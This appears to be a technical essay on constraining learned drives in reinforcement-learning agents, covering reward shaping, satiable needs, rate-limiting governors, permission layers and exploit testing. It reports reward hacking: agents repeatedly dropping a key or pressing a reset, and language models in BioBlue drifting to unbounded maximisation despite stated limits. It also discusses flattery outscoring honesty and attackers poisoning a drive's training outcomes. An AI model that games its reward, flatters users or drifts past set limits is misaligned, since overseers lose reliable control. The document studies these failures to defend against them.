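Shaping needs another correction when episodes end. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that ending an episode leaves an extra term in the return, which for a drive is −γ^T V(h_T), where T is the length of the episode. Suppose an agent can leave a building by one of two exits, and there is no discounting. The first exit gives a reward of 1, but the agent arrives hungry, with a drive of 0.64. The second gives 0.5 and leads past some food, so the agent arrives with a drive of 0. The first exit is better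 without shaping, but shaping reduces its value to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, while the second stays at 0.5. (These values leave out the starting drive, which is the same for both.) The designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, which cancels the penalty for arriving hungry and makes the first exit better again.

With this correction, the best policy ignores the needs unless they also matter for the task. This is suitable when the designer wants only faster learning, but not when a robot has to look after itself or when an agent, like the one in the three corridors, needs a lasting reason to explore.

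The drive may also keep changing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how, in 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. The agent's reward must include the effect of each change. For example, if learning raises a need's weight from 1 to 3 while the need is at 0.5, the drive rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The sums still cancel only if the agent loses about 0.5 in reward on that step, even though it did nothing.

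Most other intrinsic rewards, such as novelty bonuses, don't have the right form. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a method for converting most of them to that form. The simplest conversion, which lets the agent collect the bonus and takes it all back on the last step, could easily disrupt learning. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 640 steps, cancelling 1 point from the first step would require a penalty of about 615 points on the last. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that an earlier conversion method could still change the best policy, and proposed shrinking the added reward so that it no longer affects the policy by the end of training.

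### What the learner actually finds

A guarantee about the best policy helps only if the agent finds that policy. In Metoyer's first study, some agents settled on repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, although their own reward discouraged it. This behaviour relieved the need to grasp but left the other two needs close to their maximum. In DoorKey, with advantage normalization on, no agent did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when they grew by 1/30.

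Metoyer calculated the discounted return of these agents' behaviour at a growth rate of 1/20, including both task and intrinsic reward. Their episodes averaged −0.936, and no episode that failed to reach the goal returned more than −0.535. On each of 200 layouts, some way of solving the task would have returned at least 0.966.

Shaping rewards would probably not have prevented the failures with the reset action either, though Metoyer didn't test this. The reward for the first press would be 0.75 − 0.99 × 0 = 0.75, the same as under homeostatic reward, and rewards during most of the episode would be almost the same too. However, Metoyer cites work by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues in which a correction of this kind, which preserves the best policy, reduced some reward hacking in MiniGrid.

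### Needs that can be satisfied

Another way to constrain an agent's drives is to give it several needs that it can satisfy, instead of one quantity to maximise, as Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*. An agent that maximises food always has a reason to get more, but one whose need for food has a lower and an upper limit has a reason to stop, and even to avoid excess. It also gains less from extreme measures, because the most it can achieve is to stay within the limits. And if it has separate needs for food and water, it can't make up for a lack of water by eating more.

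Pihlakas built eight main test environments around these ideas, all small grid worlds. In one, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food in its body. In another, food grows back more slowly when little is left, and never if the agent eats it all. In a third, the agent must keep food and water within limits while collecting gold and silver, which have no upper limit.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas, 2025) tested language models on simplified versions of such tasks. At every step, the models received a text description of their situation and their rewards, which fell when they overshot a target. They often did well at first, but then shifted towards maximising a single measure without limit, long before the history filled their context windows. So telling a model about a limit doesn't ensure that the model will keep respecting it. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that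 learn from a bounded drive, because the models received their scores as text and did not train on them.

Metoyer's first study has a more direct comparison, with advantage normalization off. All 20 agents that received a fixed bonus for every event, with no limit on repeats, learned to collect it repeatedly, making about 297 pickups per episode. None of the agents with homeostatic needs did this. Bounding the reward can therefore remove some exploits, although it didn't prevent the failures with normalization on or with a reset.

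There are several objections to relying on satiable needs:

- A satisfied agent may still want certainty. If there is a 1% chance that its food will run out, a bigger store lowers its expected future drive even when it isn't hungry. The gain is small, so a small cost can outweigh it, but the agent needs some such cost or it will keep hoarding.
- An unlimited goal can outweigh limited ones. If hunger can cost at most 1 point and each gold coin earns 0.01, an agent that adds up its points will starve for 101 coins.
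- The limits can be wrong. A need for company with its set point too high produces an agent that bothers people all day, and every additional need brings another set point to get right.
- Learning can undo the balance. If a search may set any weight close to zero, several needs can turn into one. The designer would have to fix a minimum weight for each need that matters.

Pihlakas discusses two ways to keep an agent from violating safety objectives to get more gold. One, from Vamplew and colleagues, is to meet every safety objective up to a threshold before considering performance. No amount of gold can then justify a violation, but an agent that can't quite reach a threshold may never get to its task. The other is to allow small violations, with a penalty that grows exponentially with their size. For example, a penalty of 2^d − 1 for being d units outside the limits is 1 point at one unit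 and 1,023 points at ten. An agent that earns a point per coin would then accept slight hunger but would rarely risk starving. This works only if the drive doesn't cap the deviation, as it would if needs were clipped at 1.

How an agent combines its needs when choosing an action also matters. Mikeda and Goertzel score an action separately for each goal, using a geometric mean so that a high rating can't hide a low one. For ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5. They then multiply the score by one minus the strength of each objection, which they describe as having the force of a veto.

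But the formula adds the scores of the different goals, so an objection cancels only the score of the goal it belongs to. Suppose flattering a user scores 0.9 for nurturing, while an objection reduces its score for legitimacy to 0. An honest answer scores 0.4 for each. If the goals have equal weights, flattery wins 0.9 to 0.8. To make the objection a real veto, the designer would have to multiply the total by it or reject the action before scoring it.

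### Limiting how fast a drive can change

Other constraints apply to change itself. MetaMo, the mathematical framework that Mikeda and Goertzel build on, requires each update of the agent's motivational state to satisfy a contraction condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are two possible states, F is one complete update, and d measures the distance between states. If ε is 0, every update brings any two states closer together, so a small disturbance dies away. If ε is above 0, the distance eventually falls to about ε/(1 − c) or less. With c = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 0.1.

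A governor then limits the size of each step:

x' = (1 − α)x + αx*

where x* is the state the agent would otherwise move to, and α lies between 0 and 1. With x = 0.2, x* = 0.8 and α = 0.1, the state moves to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Mikeda and Goertzel apply the governor to the agent's motivational state, but a designer could apply the same formula to a weight that learning wants to change.

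The governor ensures that a single bad update can't do much damage, but the result can still be bad if the target is wrong. Suppose x is the weight of a need to keep the user talking, and anything above 0.5 is harmful. If the target stays at 0.8, the weight passes 0.5 on the seventh update and is within 0.01 of the target after 39. This slow pace gives people time to notice the problem if they are monitoring the weight, but it also means that returning to a safe value takes many updates.

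Contraction can make a bad state harder to leave. If ε is 0 and the update rule stays the same, the agent ends up in the same resting state wherever it starts. An engineer who resets the weight to 0.2 will see it climb back to 0.8, because the correction dies away like any other disturbance. To fix this, the engineer has to change whatever produces the target.

Slow change isn't necessarily stable either. For example, raising the current state x by 0.01 might raise the target x* by 0.015. With α = 0.1, the governor then turns a difference of 0.01 into 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0105. The difference grows by 5% per update, so after 50 updates it is more than eleven times as large. The governor slows this growth, but the growth would stop only if the target responded less strongly to x.

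Mikeda and Goertzel also let the agent's own goals set α:

α = α₀(1 − g_Ind) + β₀ g_Trans

The goal g_Ind (individuation) favours stability and safety limits, while g_Trans (transcendence) favours exploration and growth. With α₀ = 0.1 and β₀ = 0.2, an agent with g_Ind = 0.9 and g_Trans = 0.1 has a rate of change, α, of 0.03. If the goals shift to 0.2 and 0.8, α rises to 0.24 and the agent changes eight times as fast, so a shift in goals can loosen the limit on change.

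*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) addresses this problem by applying contraction both to the goals and to the rule that stabilises them. Differences in both then shrink by a factor of c every N steps, and by c^k after kN steps. The argument assumes that the system can enforce the contraction and that no opposing force is too strong. It is not evidence that the goals were good to begin with.

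Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't finished connecting their scoring rule to the contraction guarantee. One likely difficulty is that the agent has to pick a single act, so a tiny change in state can switch its choice from empathising to setting a boundary, and the two acts may lead to very different states. The ε in the condition would have to be large enough to cover such jumps, which would weaken the guarantee.

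### Rules that learning can't trade away

Limiting a drive still leaves the agent free to act on whatever it comes to want, so Shkolnikov's *Artificial Id* proposes putting permissions outside the drive. In this design, a separate authorization layer decides whether each action the system attempts is allowed. Another layer records which agent acted, with which tool and on whose authority.

A designer could set these permissions by type of action, budget, time and risk, and withdraw them at any point. The agent would have its own credentials, with narrower powers than the person it works for. No learned drive, however strong, could make the agent expand its own permissions, erase its records or approve an irreversible action.

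A penalty is weaker than a missing permission, because the agent can weigh a penalty against other rewards. Metoyer's first study shows the difference. These results are for DoorKey with needs growing by 1/160 per step:

| Reset action | Average area under the learning curve | Presses as a share of actions, end of training (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.042 | 6.1% |
| Costs 0.01 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
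| Costs 0.1 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
| Costs 1 | 0.816 | 0.0% |
| Not available | 0.901 | 0.0% |

Even the highest penalty, which exceeded the 0.75 that a press on the first step could earn, slowed learning somewhat, probably because agents had to learn not to press. A designer also has to guess the right penalty. In a simplified version of the task, Metoyer calculated that a perfect planner would stop pressing at a penalty of about 0.011, but real agents at 0.01 kept pressing throughout long episodes and mostly failed.

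Permissions work only if the code enforces them properly and someone has classified the actions correctly. An agent can also do harm using only allowed actions. For example, a rule that blocks refunds above $50 doesn't stop a thousand refunds of $49, so the designer also needs to limit the total. Rules for conversation are harder to write, because persuading someone to make a bad decision uses the same action as giving them good advice.

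### Choosing what may train the drive

If a drive keeps learning, whoever controls what it learns from can influence how it develops. Shkolnikov points out that an attacker could do this by altering the outcomes the drive observes or the memory it keeps between tasks, without breaking into the model or giving it a harmful command.

The system should separate trusted outcomes from claims about outcomes. If an agent handles refunds, an entry in the bank's records is a trusted outcome, while an email saying that the refund arrived is only a claim. The designer could let the drive learn from those records and use the email only as information for the current task. If an attacker feeds the agent a false outcome, blocking the harmful action might not be enough, because the false outcome could already have changed the drive. In that case, people would have to find the affected memories and weights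 and restore earlier versions.

This protects the drive from false records, but an accurate record can still measure the wrong thing. A drive trained only on completed refunds could learn to favour refunds that customers shouldn't get. Limiting the drive to trusted outcomes may also exclude useful evidence that nobody can authenticate, such as complaints.

Shkolnikov's experiment did not test this boundary. Shkolnikov also argues that training should include cases where an easy way to keep going conflicts with a rule, so that designers can see what the drive does in those cases.

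### Training against known exploits

Metoyer advises including foreseeable exploits in the search, which would give low scores to drives that fail under them. Metoyer also recommends using tasks with different structures, such as several doors or distracting objects, because both training tasks in the second study involved much the same key-and-door sequence.

A drive that passes such a test may still fail against a slightly different exploit. Suppose a search selects a drive with four needs and weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1. All the needs start at 0.5, so resetting them on the first step gives a reward of (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) × 0.25 = 0, and the drive looks safe. But an action that resets only the first two needs gives a reward of 0.5. If every reset in training affected all four needs, the search would not have penalized this weakness.

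Designers can get some idea of how well a drive resists unfamiliar exploits by keeping a few known ones out of the search and using them only for testing, as Metoyer did with the reset. The held-out exploits have to differ from the ones in training, and once designers use the results to choose between drives, they need new exploits for the next test. The test covers only exploits that somebody has thought of, and an agent in the real world may find others.
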